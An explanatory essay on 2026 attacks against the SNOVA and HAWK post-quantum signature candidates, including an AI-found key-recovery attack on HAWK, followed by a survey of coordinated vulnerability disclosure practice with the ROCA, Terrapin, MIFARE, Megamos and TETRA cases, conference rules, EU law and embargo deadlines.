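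### SNOVA: repairing the parameters

On 24 February 2026, Le and colleagues reported an attack that weakened 8 of SNOVA's 11 parameter sets, cutting the security of one from 310 bits to 181. Security fell most for the sets that gave SNOVA its main advantage, small keys and signatures.

Four of the seven attackers are also listed as NIST authors on the agency's second-round report (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2026). SNOVA's designers therefore knew that some of the people judging their scheme had also helped to attack it.

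The SNOVA team answered within a day. They thanked the seven researchers by name, agreed with the results, and said they had independently reached the same conclusions in their own report, which was already on ePrint. SNOVA belongs to the UOV family of schemes, in which the public key is a set of quadratic equations and the designers divide the unknowns into "oil" and "vinegar" variables. The team said that adding a few vinegar variables would restore the claimed security, with some increase in size, and that the attack did not threaten their preferred parameter set.

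However, the SNOVA team did not publish new parameters immediately, because Hiroki Furue and Yasuhiko Ikematsu had just posted a different attack that also affected UOV, and the team wanted more analysis of it first. The thread list of pqc-forum shows that in June Furue withdrew the complexity analysis of an attack on UOV and its variants, apparently the same one. If the team had adjusted its parameters to match his original estimate, it might have made the scheme larger for no reason.

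In May, NIST kept SNOVA in the competition and gave all the teams until 14 August to submit changes. SNOVA's designers could repair the scheme because the fix added little overhead, but HAWK's designers had no such fix.

### HAWK: the attacks before July

HAWK offered 555-byte signatures and fast signing, and it used only whole-number arithmetic, which makes it easier to implement safely than Falcon, the related scheme that NIST had already selected. Its weakness was its reliance on fairly new assumptions, which NIST asked researchers to examine. In December 2025, Liu's (2025) *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* had also invited, on NIST's behalf, attacks on all the candidates and reports of errors in their specifications and security proofs.

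In 2024, Luo and colleagues found a problem with HAWK's original security proof. The proof assumed that an attacker who has seen some short vectors in a lattice can't produce another one, but they found a symmetry of the lattice, called an automorphism, that turns a known short vector into a new one. The HAWK team fixed the assumption by no longer counting vectors produced by this symmetry as new.

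That raised the question of whether there were other symmetries. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that anyone who knew a nontrivial automorphism of a particular kind could reduce HAWK key recovery to a problem in a lattice of at most half the size, which would halve the security in bits. Pulles, one of HAWK's designers, had therefore helped publish an attack on his own scheme that was complete except for finding the automorphism. Nobody knew how to do that, so the result didn't yet affect HAWK.

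In June 2026, *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) disproved a different claim, that HAWK has the BUFF properties. These go beyond preventing forgery. One of them, for instance, stops a person from registering a second public key under which somebody else's signature also appears valid. HAWK's designers claimed these properties in its specification without adding the extra processing normally used to get them. The claim was false because the software for checking signatures accepted badly formed public keys chosen by an attacker. The attack doesn't reveal anybody's secret key.

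On 25 June, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) published a much more alarming paper, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*. They conjectured that an ordinary computer could recover a HAWK key in *polynomial time*, meaning that the work grows only as a fixed power of the scheme's size. If they were right, modestly larger keys would not have made HAWK secure.

Their method randomly disguises the public key and checks whether the disguised version is unusually easy to solve. If it isn't, the attacker tries another disguise. Each attempt takes polynomial time, so the whole attack does too if the expected number of attempts is polynomial. They estimated that number using four heuristics they hadn't tested, and stated in the abstract that they did not claim HAWK was broken.

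Saarinen tried to build the attack with two AI models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, giving them perhaps a few hundred prompts over 48 hours. According to his *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, 17 of 2,467 attempts passed the test at a toy size of n = 8, and none of 51 passed at n = 16. The second result proves little by itself, because even at the n = 8 success rate, one would expect only about 0.35 successes in 51 attempts.

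The stronger evidence came from the *class number*, which indicates how rare the easy cases are. Its typical value rose about 360-fold, from 242 to 87,330, when n doubled. HAWK-512 uses n = 512, and the attack would require an infeasible number of attempts long before n reached that size.

Saarinen traced the error to the fourth heuristic. Nelson and colleagues had estimated the chance of an easy case by counting the possible cases, but left out a large class of them. On 30 June, five days after posting, they acknowledged the mistake in a note added to their abstract and said the attack appeared to take longer than polynomial time. They thanked Saarinen and Apon, with whom they had discussed it, and the HAWK team. Saarinen (2026) gave the full refutation on 5 July in *HAWK "Guessing Game" is not Polynomial-Time*, with his code and data and a machine-checked proof that the attack is slower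 than polynomial under stated assumptions.

Open posting worked nearly as well as it can in this case. The authors clearly marked their conjecture as such, other people tested it within days, and the correction appeared where readers would see it. Several specialists still did a good deal of work that an experiment at n = 16 might have saved. By then Anthropic may already have told HAWK's designers about a different attack that did work.

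### How the successful attack works

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the missing symmetry. A HAWK secret key is a two-by-two matrix B whose entries are polynomials, and the public key Q = B\*B records the lengths and angles of B's columns but hides the columns. The attack looks for the matrix V = B⁻¹τ(B), where τ flips the sign of every odd power in a polynomial, so V measures how the secret key changes under that flip. An attacker can't compute V directly without B, but Straznickas and Weis show that V satisfies two sets of linear equations whose coefficients anyone can compute from the public key. The whole-number solutions of these equations form a lattice with half as many dimensions as the original, and V is one of its shortest vectors. The attacker finds all the shortest vectors, of which there are 258 for HAWK-256, and a simple check on odd and even entries leaves only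 V and −V. Either one supplies the symmetry that van Gent and Pulles needed, and their method then produces a working key.

The expensive part is finding the shortest vectors, which gets exponentially harder as the dimension of the search grows. Straznickas and Weis give the dimensions for all three versions and the costs for the larger two, and Anthropic gives the cost for HAWK-256:

| Version | Search dimension before | Search dimension after | Cost before | Cost after |
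|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 | 129 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The amounts of computation in the first row are probably in a different unit from the others. A modern processor core performs 2^38 simple operations in a minute or two, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's code is expected to take about 3 hours 42 minutes on a server with 96 cores. The figures for the larger versions are estimated numbers of logic gates, and nobody can test them by running the attack.

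Anthropic described the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. That fits the search dimensions better than the work needed to break HAWK-512, which fell from 2^150 to 2^108. The drop still meant that HAWK-512 no longer met NIST's lowest security level, which its designers, Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, had claimed for it. Schemes at that level are meant to be as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key.

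HAWK's designers already knew most of the techniques behind the attack. Besides the work by Pulles, it uses Léo Ducas's method for finding short vectors, and Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) lists Ducas among the team. Anthropic's system nearly missed the idea too. Several copies of the model were working together, and the first to consider the idea rejected it as infeasible before a second worked out how to use it.

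### The withdrawal

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June (it hasn't said on what day) and announced it on pqc-forum on 28 July. Its code recovers keys only for HAWK-256 and rejects the larger versions, on which nobody could finish an attack anyway. To show that a recovered key works, the code signs a message with it and passes the signature to NIST's reference software, according to The Hacker News. Users can also generate a fresh key and attack that, so they don't have to trust an example that Anthropic chose.

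Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells reviews of organisations' cryptography, reports that a cryptographer confirmed the result in the forum discussion within about five hours. The HAWK team withdrew the scheme on 29 July, roughly 17 hours after the announcement.

The Hacker News reports that the team had considered repairs, including doubling the parameters or moving to lattices with a more complicated structure, but concluded that either would make HAWK uncompetitive. According to a forum comparison relayed by Qtonic Quantum, HAWK-1024 needs about as much space for a public key and a signature together as ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of a lattice signature scheme that NIST has already standardised. Users who had to adopt HAWK-1024 to get the security that HAWK-512 had promised would have little reason to choose it over the existing standard. Repairing HAWK would therefore have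 removed its main selling point, compactness, while SNOVA had needed only a few more variables.

In the same thread, a researcher disclosed the separate attack made with GPT-5.6. According to Qtonic Quantum, it gave a weaker result than Anthropic's and existed in a draft dated 17 July, eleven days before Anthropic's post. The evidence for that date is weak, because it is second-hand and the researcher revealed the draft only after Anthropic had published, so it can't establish who was first. The existence of a second attack is easier to believe, because human researchers were also making progress in attacking HAWK. *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), which ePrint received on 30 July, gives another way to shrink the search.

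The speed of all this worried some participants. Qtonic Quantum reports that within hours they were arguing that attacks found with AI should come with machine-checkable proofs or working demonstrations on small targets, because nobody has time to check every claim by hand. The HAWK attack came with a demonstration, which is probably why the forum could accept it in an evening. Another attack came without a demonstration, and Saarinen needed two days to find the flaw in it.

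### Whether the private notice was worth it

HAWK's designers had between four and eight weeks' notice, depending on when in June Anthropic wrote to them. SIKE's had eight days.

The strongest argument for the wait is that it allowed time to verify the result. The researcher who guided the model wasn't an expert in lattice cryptography, and Anthropic was about to tell the press that an AI had broken a serious candidate. In its forum post, the company thanked the HAWK team for feedback and for helping to verify the result. The Hacker News couldn't establish whether the team had reviewed the proof, run the code, or both. The team's help was probably most useful for the estimates on HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024. For HAWK-256, a key that signs messages successfully is already convincing proof, and checking one takes less than a month.

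The wait also gave the designers time to look for a repair in private and find that they didn't have a good one. That was considerate, and it may have spared the forum hasty patches like the one proposed for SIKE. But the value of waiting is easy to exaggerate. SNOVA's designers answered publicly and in detail within a day, although their own parallel research had prepared them. HAWK's designers could have said publicly that they were studying the attack and taken the same few weeks to decide. NIST's deadline for changes was still more than two weeks away when they withdrew.

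The delay hurt other researchers, who went on treating HAWK as a sound candidate while the designers knew of the attack and the public didn't. It is unclear whether Anthropic wrote to the designers before or after Nelson and colleagues posted their conjecture on 25 June, but the designers certainly knew of the real attack by July, when Saarinen finished his refutation, which showed that a different attack on HAWK failed. His work corrected a false claim and tested a useful way of checking papers, but he might have spent those days differently had he known. The GPT-5.6 attack also targeted a scheme that somebody else had already broken.

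The designers may have been in an awkward position too. If Anthropic had already contacted them about the working attack, they kept quiet about it when they responded to Nelson and colleagues about an attack that failed.

Delay can also cause quarrels over credit, because two teams that both hold back their results can each sincerely believe they were first. With HAWK, the dispute was mild. Cong Ling, who co-wrote the June conjecture, wrote to pqc-forum on 30 July, in a message that Saarinen reproduces. He pointed out that his group had presented a related method at Eurocrypt earlier in the year, which potentially reduced HAWK key recovery to a smaller problem. He didn't accuse anyone of taking the idea, and conceded that "we were outpaced by AI in both cases". The GPT-5.6 attack's author had more to lose, since a draft from 17 July would have come first if Anthropic hadn't already finished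 its paper and sent it to HAWK's designers. Nobody outside those two groups could have known that.

A week or so of notice, with a fixed publication date, would have provided most of the benefits with much less delay. The designers could have checked the HAWK-256 attack and pointed out any obvious error in the larger estimates, and everyone else would have known by early July at the latest. The extra weeks would be easier to defend if the result had depended on a long proof that only a few people could follow, or if someone had found HAWK in a product. As far as anyone has reported, neither was true. The later date also suited Anthropic, which released the HAWK and AES results together.

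## Reporting an attack on cryptography in use

Anthropic's private notice to HAWK's designers was a courtesy. When people already rely on the cryptography, private notice is meant to protect them, and it takes more than one message. The usual steps are:

1. Find out who can repair the flaw.
2. Write a report that they can reproduce.
3. Bring in a coordinator if many vendors share the flaw.
4. Agree a publication date.
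5. Obtain identifiers for the flaw.
6. Test the repair.
7. Publish.

The amount of work depends on where the flaw is. ROCA, a 2017 attack, recovered secret keys that faulty chips generated. Terrapin, from 2023, let an attacker tamper with connections over SSH, the protocol administrators use to control remote servers. Both teams followed roughly these steps, but the ROCA team published more than eight months after first giving notice, while the Terrapin team gave at least one vendor a month's notice.

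### Finding who can repair the flaw

If the flaw is a bug in one library, its maintainers can repair it alone. *Terrapin Attack* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk, 2023) describes such a bug in AsyncSSH, a Python SSH library. Its server accepted a login request before encryption had started. An attacker who controlled the network and had an account on the server could log another user into that account without the user noticing, then read whatever they typed. AsyncSSH's developers tightened its handling of such messages in version 2.14.1, and other SSH programs did not have to change.

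A flaw in a protocol affects every program that follows the specification. One maintainer can't fix it alone by departing from the specification, because the repaired program might no longer connect to the others. The maintainers have to agree on a change that works between old and new versions, and a standards body eventually has to write it down.

Hardware is even harder to fix. A chip maker can correct the chips it makes from now on, but the old ones are inside other companies' products, and the chip maker often doesn't know who owns those products.

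The Terrapin team had to find the makers of dozens of SSH programs. According to the team's list of affected software, they started from public lists of SSH clients and servers, added programs found in their internet scans, and contacted the makers of those that supported the vulnerable encryption modes. They couldn't reach some makers because they found no security contact or got no reply.

Albrecht and Paterson describe this as a common problem. Some vendors have never handled a report before and have no process for an unsolicited one. The researcher may then have to suggest a repair and review the vendor's patches. Other vendors repair the flaw but never tell their users that the update concerns security, so users have little reason to install it quickly. Albrecht and Paterson advise researchers to discuss among themselves whom they consider themselves responsible to before they write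 to anyone. Having settled this helps if the vendor asks for silence.

### Writing a report that the vendor can reproduce

A report should give the affected versions, the steps of the attack, what the attacker must already control, and any proposed repair. A working demonstration makes the report much harder to dismiss. Building one can be laborious, and Albrecht and Paterson note that most of the effort often goes into message formats and message order rather than the cryptography.

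Vendors sometimes underestimate an attack that looks hard to carry out. When MEGA, a cloud storage company, responded to one attack, it said that the attack required a user to log in 512 times and that, according to its logs, no user had done so. Within a couple of months, other researchers had reduced the number to six, and a few months later a third team reduced it to two. Later work is likely to improve an attack in this way, so the first figure is not a reliable safety margin. Albrecht and Paterson nevertheless count MEGA among the vendors that made disclosure a good experience.

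Researchers are tempted to exaggerate a flaw, because a severe one brings them more prestige. An exaggerated warning can drive people away from a sound product to a worse one. Researchers should therefore state plainly in their report what the attack can't do. This also helps later, because Albrecht and Paterson find that vendors often start to play down a flaw as publication approaches and the conversation moves from engineers to senior managers.

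### Coordinators, dates and identifiers

A coordinator is an organisation that passes a report to many vendors and helps them publish together. National computer emergency response teams and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University do this. Coordinators know whom to contact, but the finder loses some control over what vendors receive.

Albrecht and Paterson reported an earlier attack on SSH through a British government body, the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure. The developers of OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH program, then said publicly that they couldn't assess the attack because the report lacked technical detail, which the Centre would not share. Albrecht and Paterson advise against intermediaries partly because of this experience, but that advice seems too strong for a flaw shared by a hundred companies. A finder can use a coordinator's contacts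 and still send the full technical report directly to the main maintainers.

Somebody has to coordinate the vendors' repairs, because the first vendor to publish one can reveal the flaw in everybody else's product. Böhme and colleagues report that this happened with the flaws in libzerocoin, a prototype payment library that several currencies had copied. One project patched, and an attacker exploited another that hadn't. The first project that the finders told wouldn't say which of its competitors were vulnerable. The developers of Zcash were better prepared for a flaw of their own, because they already had mutual disclosure agreements with the two largest competitors that used their code. They told both competitors about the flaw two weeks after repairing it, with publication to follow within 90 days.

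For software, researchers typically propose 90 days. Albrecht and Paterson consider that unrealistic from the start for flaws in hardware.

The usual identifier is a CVE number, from a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Administrators use it to match a warning from one company with a patch from another. Terrapin received three, one for the protocol and two for bugs in AsyncSSH, so users could see that fixing one did not fix the others. ROCA's number was reserved only on 15 October 2017, five days after Microsoft and Google had published advisories about the flaw, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2017-15361* (2017).

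### Testing the repair and publishing

Before publication, the finder should run the attack against the repaired version and check that the repair covers every variant. The finder should also check what happens when a repaired program communicates with an old one, since most users will be in that position for a while.

Besides writing the paper, Albrecht and Paterson usually brief a journalist in advance and sometimes set up a website that explains in plain language what is broken and which products have patches. They regard logos and stickers as "highly optional". A tool that lets people check whether they are affected is more useful, although it can also help attackers choose targets.

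### ROCA: eight months for a flaw in chips

An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can find the primes has the secret key. Searching for primes is slow on a small chip, and Infineon's software library searched only among primes with a particular structure. In *ROCA*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) report that they noticed this structure while studying the statistics of many keys exported from smartcards, without needing to take a chip apart or read its code.

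The structure made the primes much easier to find. The researchers estimated that breaking a 1024-bit key would take 97 days on one processor core and cost $40 to $80 in rented computing. A 2048-bit key, then a common choice, would take about 141 years on one core and cost $20,000 to $40,000. An attacker needed only the public key and could finish in days by dividing the work among thousands of cores. The flaw was present in devices that had held official security certifications since at least 2012.

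The dates, all in 2017, come mainly from the researchers' own page:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| End of January | The researchers found the flaw. |
| 1 February | They told Infineon, which had eight months before publication. |
| May to October | They worked with Infineon and other affected companies on repairs. |
| 10 October | Microsoft, Google and others published advisories about affected security chips in computers. |
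| 16 October | The researchers announced the flaw and released tools for testing keys. |
| 30 October | They published the full paper, including the factoring method. |
| 2 November | They presented it at a conference. |

Infineon had 257 days' notice before the announcement, and the public then had two weeks to find and replace weak keys before the method appeared.

The two weeks were less safe than they look. The structure leaves a trace in the public key, so the testing tools can recognise a weak key almost instantly. Because the tools were open source, a capable cryptographer could also learn a good deal about the structure from them. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange later described reconstructing the attack from the limited disclosure. The researchers could hardly have avoided revealing this information, because owners needed a way to check whether their keys were weak.

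Updating the chip's software did not strengthen keys the chip had already generated, so owners had to create new keys and stop trusting the old ones. In its *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017), CERT-EU told organisations to replace both vulnerable keys and vulnerable devices. Where no update existed, Nemec and colleagues suggested generating the key elsewhere and importing it, or switching to elliptic-curve cryptography, which the flaw did not affect. As a last resort, they proposed unusual key lengths, such as 3936 bits, against which their attack worked poorly, but warned that a better attack might remove this protection.

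At the time of the announcement, the researchers had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought there might be 100 to 1,000 times as many. Estonia's national identity cards were among the affected products. The Estonian authorities learned of the flaw at the end of August, nearly seven months after Infineon did, and told the public on 5 September. They suspended the affected certificates in early November, a few days after the method was published.

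Eight months was a reasonable period for repairing chips in laptops, passports and payment systems, but in that time people went on creating weak keys and governments went on issuing cards. The finders had noticed the flaw by looking at keys, and others with a large collection could have done the same. Telling the largest operators of identity systems earlier would have risked a leak, but it would have given Estonia more than two months to replace the keys of hundreds of thousands of people.

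### Terrapin: repairing a protocol at both ends

SSH numbers the messages in each direction but doesn't transmit the numbers. Each computer keeps its own count. Once encryption starts, the check that protects each message includes the count, so if an attacker removes a message, the counts no longer match and the connection fails.

The two computers also count the unencrypted messages of the *handshake*, in which they agree on keys, but nothing verifies the count at that stage. SSH allows a message called IGNORE, which the recipient counts and throws away. Suppose the server sends three handshake messages, numbered 0, 1 and 2, so that its first two encrypted messages will be numbers 3 and 4. An attacker between the two computers sends the client one IGNORE message during the handshake, so the client has counted four messages and expects number 4 next. If the attacker then removes number 3,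 the client receives number 4 as expected and doesn't detect the deletion.

*Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH* (2026) attributes this to two design flaws. The server's signature covers only part of the handshake, so it doesn't expose the extra message, and SSH doesn't restart the count when encryption begins. Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk found that the attack always works against ChaCha20-Poly1305, a popular encryption mode, if the attacker can guess the length of the missing message. Against another mode, it worked in 0.03% to 84% of attempts, depending on the software and the variant of the attack.

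The attacker can't read the connection but can benefit from removing a message called EXTINFO, in which the server lists optional features. Without it, the client may log in with a weaker signature method, and OpenSSH 9.5 turns off a defence against guessing what people type from the timing of their keystrokes.

Albrecht and Paterson helped prove a security theorem about SSH after an earlier proof had failed to rule out their attack. The Terrapin attack succeeded because their new model also contained a false simplifying assumption. A vendor that sincerely cites a security proof in response to a report may therefore still be wrong.

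The researchers were already scanning SSH servers in June 2023. In October they counted 15.2 million on the internet and found that 71.6% supported at least one affected mode, though they put the figure at 77% or more on their website. According to Help Net Security's *SSH vulnerability exploitable in Terrapin attacks (CVE-2023-48795)* (2023), the researchers contacted nearly 30 providers of SSH software before publication. Pence (2023), in *Re: Terrapin*, quotes one provider's statement that it was notified on 17 November, 31 days before the embargo ended on 18 December. OpenSSH's developers probably heard earlier, since they designed the fix that the other providers adopted.

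Pence, who sells his own SSH program, wrote as if he had only just learned that some developers had known in advance. The researchers list his program among those whose developers they contacted. Their message may never have reached him, which can easily happen when a small team writes to so many companies.

The repair, called *strict key exchange*, restarts the count when encryption begins, and it ends the connection if an unnecessary message arrives during the handshake. A program signals support for the repair by adding a name to a list that SSH programs already exchange. Old programs can therefore still connect, but the repair works only if both ends have it. Bäumer (2023) put that warning in bold type in *CVE-2023-48795* on 18 December and suggested turning off the affected modes in the meantime. The researchers published the paper the same day, with a scanner that checks for the flaw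 but doesn't carry out the attack.

They published everything after the embargo, although a lot of software was still vulnerable. The fixed version of Dropbear, an SSH program whose developers the team had contacted, has a 2024 version number. Microsoft told the researchers that it wouldn't send the fix for Windows' built-in SSH program through Windows Update, and they advised users to install it by hand. The fixed version of PuTTY, a popular client, warns users before it connects to a server on which the attack would still work.

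Vendors and finders disagreed a little about the severity. OpenSSH called the impact "very limited" in its release notes, and said the most serious effect was on the keystroke defence. Its developer Damien Miller later also listed the weaker login signatures in *SSH: the Terrapin attack and Strict KEX*, though he still judged the practical effect limited. The researchers told administrators that the problem was probably not urgent, since the attacker must be able to intercept and change traffic. That modest threat makes full publication easier to defend. Administrators could turn off the weak modes at once, and many would not have known to update both client and server without an explanation.

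In *Terrapin Attack*, Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk (2025) counted more than 30 programs that supported the repair and about 11 million servers that offered it. If the total number of servers has stayed near its 2023 level, about four million still lack the repair, though some of these may use only unaffected modes. The formal standard took longer to change. *SSH Strict KEX extension* (Miller, 2025) was still a draft in November 2025, nearly two years after the attack was published.

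Many vendors had also implemented the repair badly. *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten SSH servers by sending them long sequences of valid and invalid messages and inferring from the replies which rules each one followed. Seven broke the rules of strict key exchange. An incomplete repair is easy to miss because the program still works in normal use.

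The same tests exposed two critical holes. The SSH server that comes with the programming language Erlang let anyone who could reach it run their own code on it without logging in. Tectia SSH, a commercial product, let an attacker log a victim into the attacker's account, much as in AsyncSSH. The researchers reported both privately. Erlang's developers released a corrected version, and Cisco and NetApp then had to publish lists of their own products that contained the Erlang code. Tectia's vendor sent its customers an update and paid a €2,000 bounty to the researchers, who were still able to publish.

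### MIFARE Classic: a court refuses to stop a paper

Some vendors go to court, as the Dutch company NXP did over its MIFARE Classic contactless chip. The chip used a secret cipher, and NXP had sold it in enormous numbers for transport tickets and building passes. In March 2008, researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen told the Dutch government and NXP that they had worked out the cipher and could clone cards. They planned to present their paper in October. Their most serious attack recovered a secret key in less than a second, after one or two exchanges with a genuine card reader.

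NXP asked a court in Arnhem to forbid publication, arguing that the paper would show criminals how to copy cards and that its customers needed far longer than seven months to replace their cards and readers. The university argued that it was entitled to publish its research, that others had already revealed parts of the cipher, and that building owners needed to know how weak their locks were.

On 18 July 2008 the court ruled for the university. It held that banning the paper would restrict the researchers' freedom of expression, which the European Convention on Human Rights protects, and that NXP had not shown strong enough grounds for a ban. It also attributed the harm to NXP's decision to make and sell a defective chip rather than to the paper describing the defects.

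That last argument is less convincing than the first. NXP was responsible for the weak chip, but the paper might still have harmed a tenant whose office pass could be copied. The better reason for allowing publication is that the flaw could not be patched in cards already issued. Operators had to replace the cards, and had little reason to spend the money while the danger was only a rumour. The researchers presented the paper in October as planned, and operators such as Transport for London moved to newer chips over the following years.

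### Megamos: a court stops a paper for two years

Flavio Garcia, one of the MIFARE researchers, later worked with Roel Verdult and Barış Ege on Megamos Crypto, the cipher in a chip that stops a car's engine from starting without the right key. Many Volkswagen cars used it, as did cars from several other manufacturers. The researchers told the chip's maker about their findings in November 2012, about nine months before they were due to present their paper at the USENIX Security conference. Volkswagen heard of the findings only in the spring of 2013 and applied to the High Court in London for an injunction.

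Volkswagen argued that the cipher was confidential, that the paper would help thieves steal cars, and that it could not quickly replace the chips in millions of vehicles. It would accept a version that left out the cipher. The researchers refused, because other scientists could not check the attacks without it. They added that they had extracted the cipher from a commercial program for copying car keys, where it had been available since 2009, and that they had given the chip's maker ample warning.

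The origin of that program hurt their case. The judge thought it likely that somebody had obtained the cipher improperly and that the researchers should have realised this. He accepted that academic free speech was valuable, but put the security of millions of cars first and granted an interim injunction in June 2013. He also regarded their appeal to responsible disclosure as a justification for something they had already decided to do.

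The paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed, after the parties reached an agreement. The delay may have given manufacturers time to choose better chips for new models, but it did little for existing owners, most of whom did not know they had anything to replace. A thief could still buy the program from which the researchers had taken the cipher.

The two rulings, often contrasted as Dutch openness against English caution, also rested on different facts. The Nijmegen team had analysed a chip that anyone could buy, while the Megamos team relied on a program of doubtful origin, which gave Volkswagen a claim about confidential information. A researcher who can choose between the two methods should analyse the product itself, even though it takes more work, and record how they obtained each piece of information. The Megamos case also shows the risk of telling only the component's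 maker. Volkswagen, which had to answer to drivers, learned of the attack months after the maker did.

### TETRA: a secret standard with no simple repair

TETRA is a radio standard that police forces, armies and infrastructure operators use in many countries. Its publisher, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), gave the encryption algorithms only to companies that signed a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm, extracted the algorithms from a commercial radio instead, so they had not promised anyone secrecy.

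They found five vulnerabilities. The most notorious was in TEA1, an algorithm meant for wider export. It accepts an 80-bit key but internally reduces it to 32 bits, leaving about four billion possibilities, which an ordinary computer can search in about a minute. Another flaw, which affected every standard algorithm, let an attacker on the radio network recover encrypted traffic by manipulating the network time that radios receive.

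Midnight Blue reported the flaws to the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre in December 2021. The centre helped the team inform police forces, intelligence services, manufacturers and operators over more than a year and a half. Midnight Blue announced the flaws on 24 July 2023 and gave the technical details at conferences in August.

The researchers called the shortened TEA1 key a deliberate backdoor. ETSI rejected the word and said that export rules had determined the algorithm's strength. Both sides agree on the important fact that somebody weakened the algorithm on purpose, but they differ over whether the buyers should have known. Most buyers could not have found out, because the algorithm was secret and the advertised key length was 80 bits.

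Manufacturers could fix some of the flaws with new firmware, but no patch could make TEA1 strong. Its users had to move to another algorithm or add a second layer of encryption. ETSI had already revised its standard in 2022, and in late 2023 it agreed to make the algorithms public. An operator that followed the 2023 advice to add a second layer might have bought a product that also used a shortened key, of 56 bits instead of 128, as Midnight Blue reported in 2025.

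The long embargo was easier to justify than in the other cases, because the users included emergency services and replacing their radios takes years. The coordinator also reached government users whose names were not public, which the finders could not easily have done themselves.

### What conferences require

Conferences have some power that courts and vendors lack, because they can reject the paper. In its calls for papers in recent years, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has told authors who find a vulnerability in a deployed system to avoid needless harm to its users and to protect them where possible. The symposium considers 45 to 90 days' notice to the vendor before publication consistent with that duty. Authors may submit a paper before telling the vendor, but they must describe what they have done or plan to do.

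Under that last rule, reviewers may learn of a flaw before the company that can repair it. Reviewers promise confidentiality, but each additional reader could leak the flaw, so a cautious author will write to the vendor first.

Since 2025, USENIX Security has required a discussion of ethics in every submission, and it expects authors to share their code and data or explain why they can't. For an attack on a deployed system, the two demands can conflict, because the code that lets reviewers check the result may also be a working exploit. Bäumer and colleagues included attack code for both critical vulnerabilities with their study of strict key exchange, which they published at another conference, ACM CCS. Their ethics statement lists which vendors had confirmed the flaws and which had released updates, and gives a planned date for the one disclosure still pending.

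Fewer papers of this kind appear at purely theoretical cryptography conferences. Albrecht and Paterson complain that reviewers there often consider attacks on real products too narrow to be science. The researchers who most need advice on disclosure may therefore have to look for it outside their field.

### What European law now asks of manufacturers

These rules all bind the researcher, while the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on manufacturers of products with digital elements. Its reporting rules apply from 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on the market.

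When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a repair or other remedy becoming available. The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and what they can do. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines, except that the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification.

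A researcher's private report doesn't trigger this deadline, because the rule requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw. ROCA and Terrapin probably wouldn't have triggered it, as neither team reported any use by criminals. But if evidence of exploitation appears during an embargo, the manufacturer can no longer keep the matter between itself and the researcher. It would be sensible for the two to agree in advance how to respond.

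While the law was being drafted, many security specialists objected that early reports would give governments a collection of unrepaired flaws, which spies might use or thieves might steal. The final text lets the national team that first receives a report delay sharing it for security reasons. Fewer people then hold the details, but the first team still receives them before a repair exists.

The Act's remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports, and they will have to provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to its maintainer. If companies comply, a team like Terrapin's should spend less time finding whom to contact, though volunteers who maintain free software outside any business are mostly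 exempt.

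## How long to hold an attack back

Most finders who need a publication date use the waiting period of an organisation that handles many flaws. The best-known periods are 14, 45 and 90 days, but each starts from a different event, so the shortest isn't necessarily the strictest.

### The deadlines in force

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) sets a limit of 45 days from the initial report for holding back a vulnerability, whether or not a patch exists. It announced this limit in October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000) and keeps it in its current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. But its advice to vendors counts the 45 days from its first attempt to contact them, even if they never open the email.

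Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used products, including Google's own. It gives vendors 90 days from the report to release a patch (Google Project Zero, 2019). If a vendor releases one in time, the team waits 30 days after the patch before publishing details, so that users can install it. For example, if a vendor releases a patch on day 47, the team publishes the details on day 77.

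The security teams of Linux distributions, the versions of the operating system that companies and volunteers package for users, share a private mailing list. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets the list's maximum embargo at 14 days and asks for fewer than seven. The list exists mainly to give distributions time to prepare a repair that the software's own developers have already written. Writing one in that time would be very hard.

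The Linux kernel's security team starts counting the delay before disclosure only when a fix is ready, according to *Security bugs* in the kernel documentation.

| Body | When the clock starts | Normal wait | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Initial report, or first attempt to contact the vendor | 45 days | Less if attackers are using the flaw; more if a standard or core system component must change |
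| Google Project Zero | Report to the vendor | 90 days, plus 30 if a patch is out by then | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw; up to 14 days' grace for a promised patch |
| Openwall's distributions list | First message to the list | At most 14 days | Reporters may not ask for more |
| Linux kernel security team | Fix is ready | At most 7 days | 14 days for a critical flaw |

If a finder writes to the kernel team and the distributions at the same time, the distributions' time limit for holding the attack back starts before anyone has a fix. The kernel team therefore asks finders not to write to the distributions until its developers have accepted a fix.

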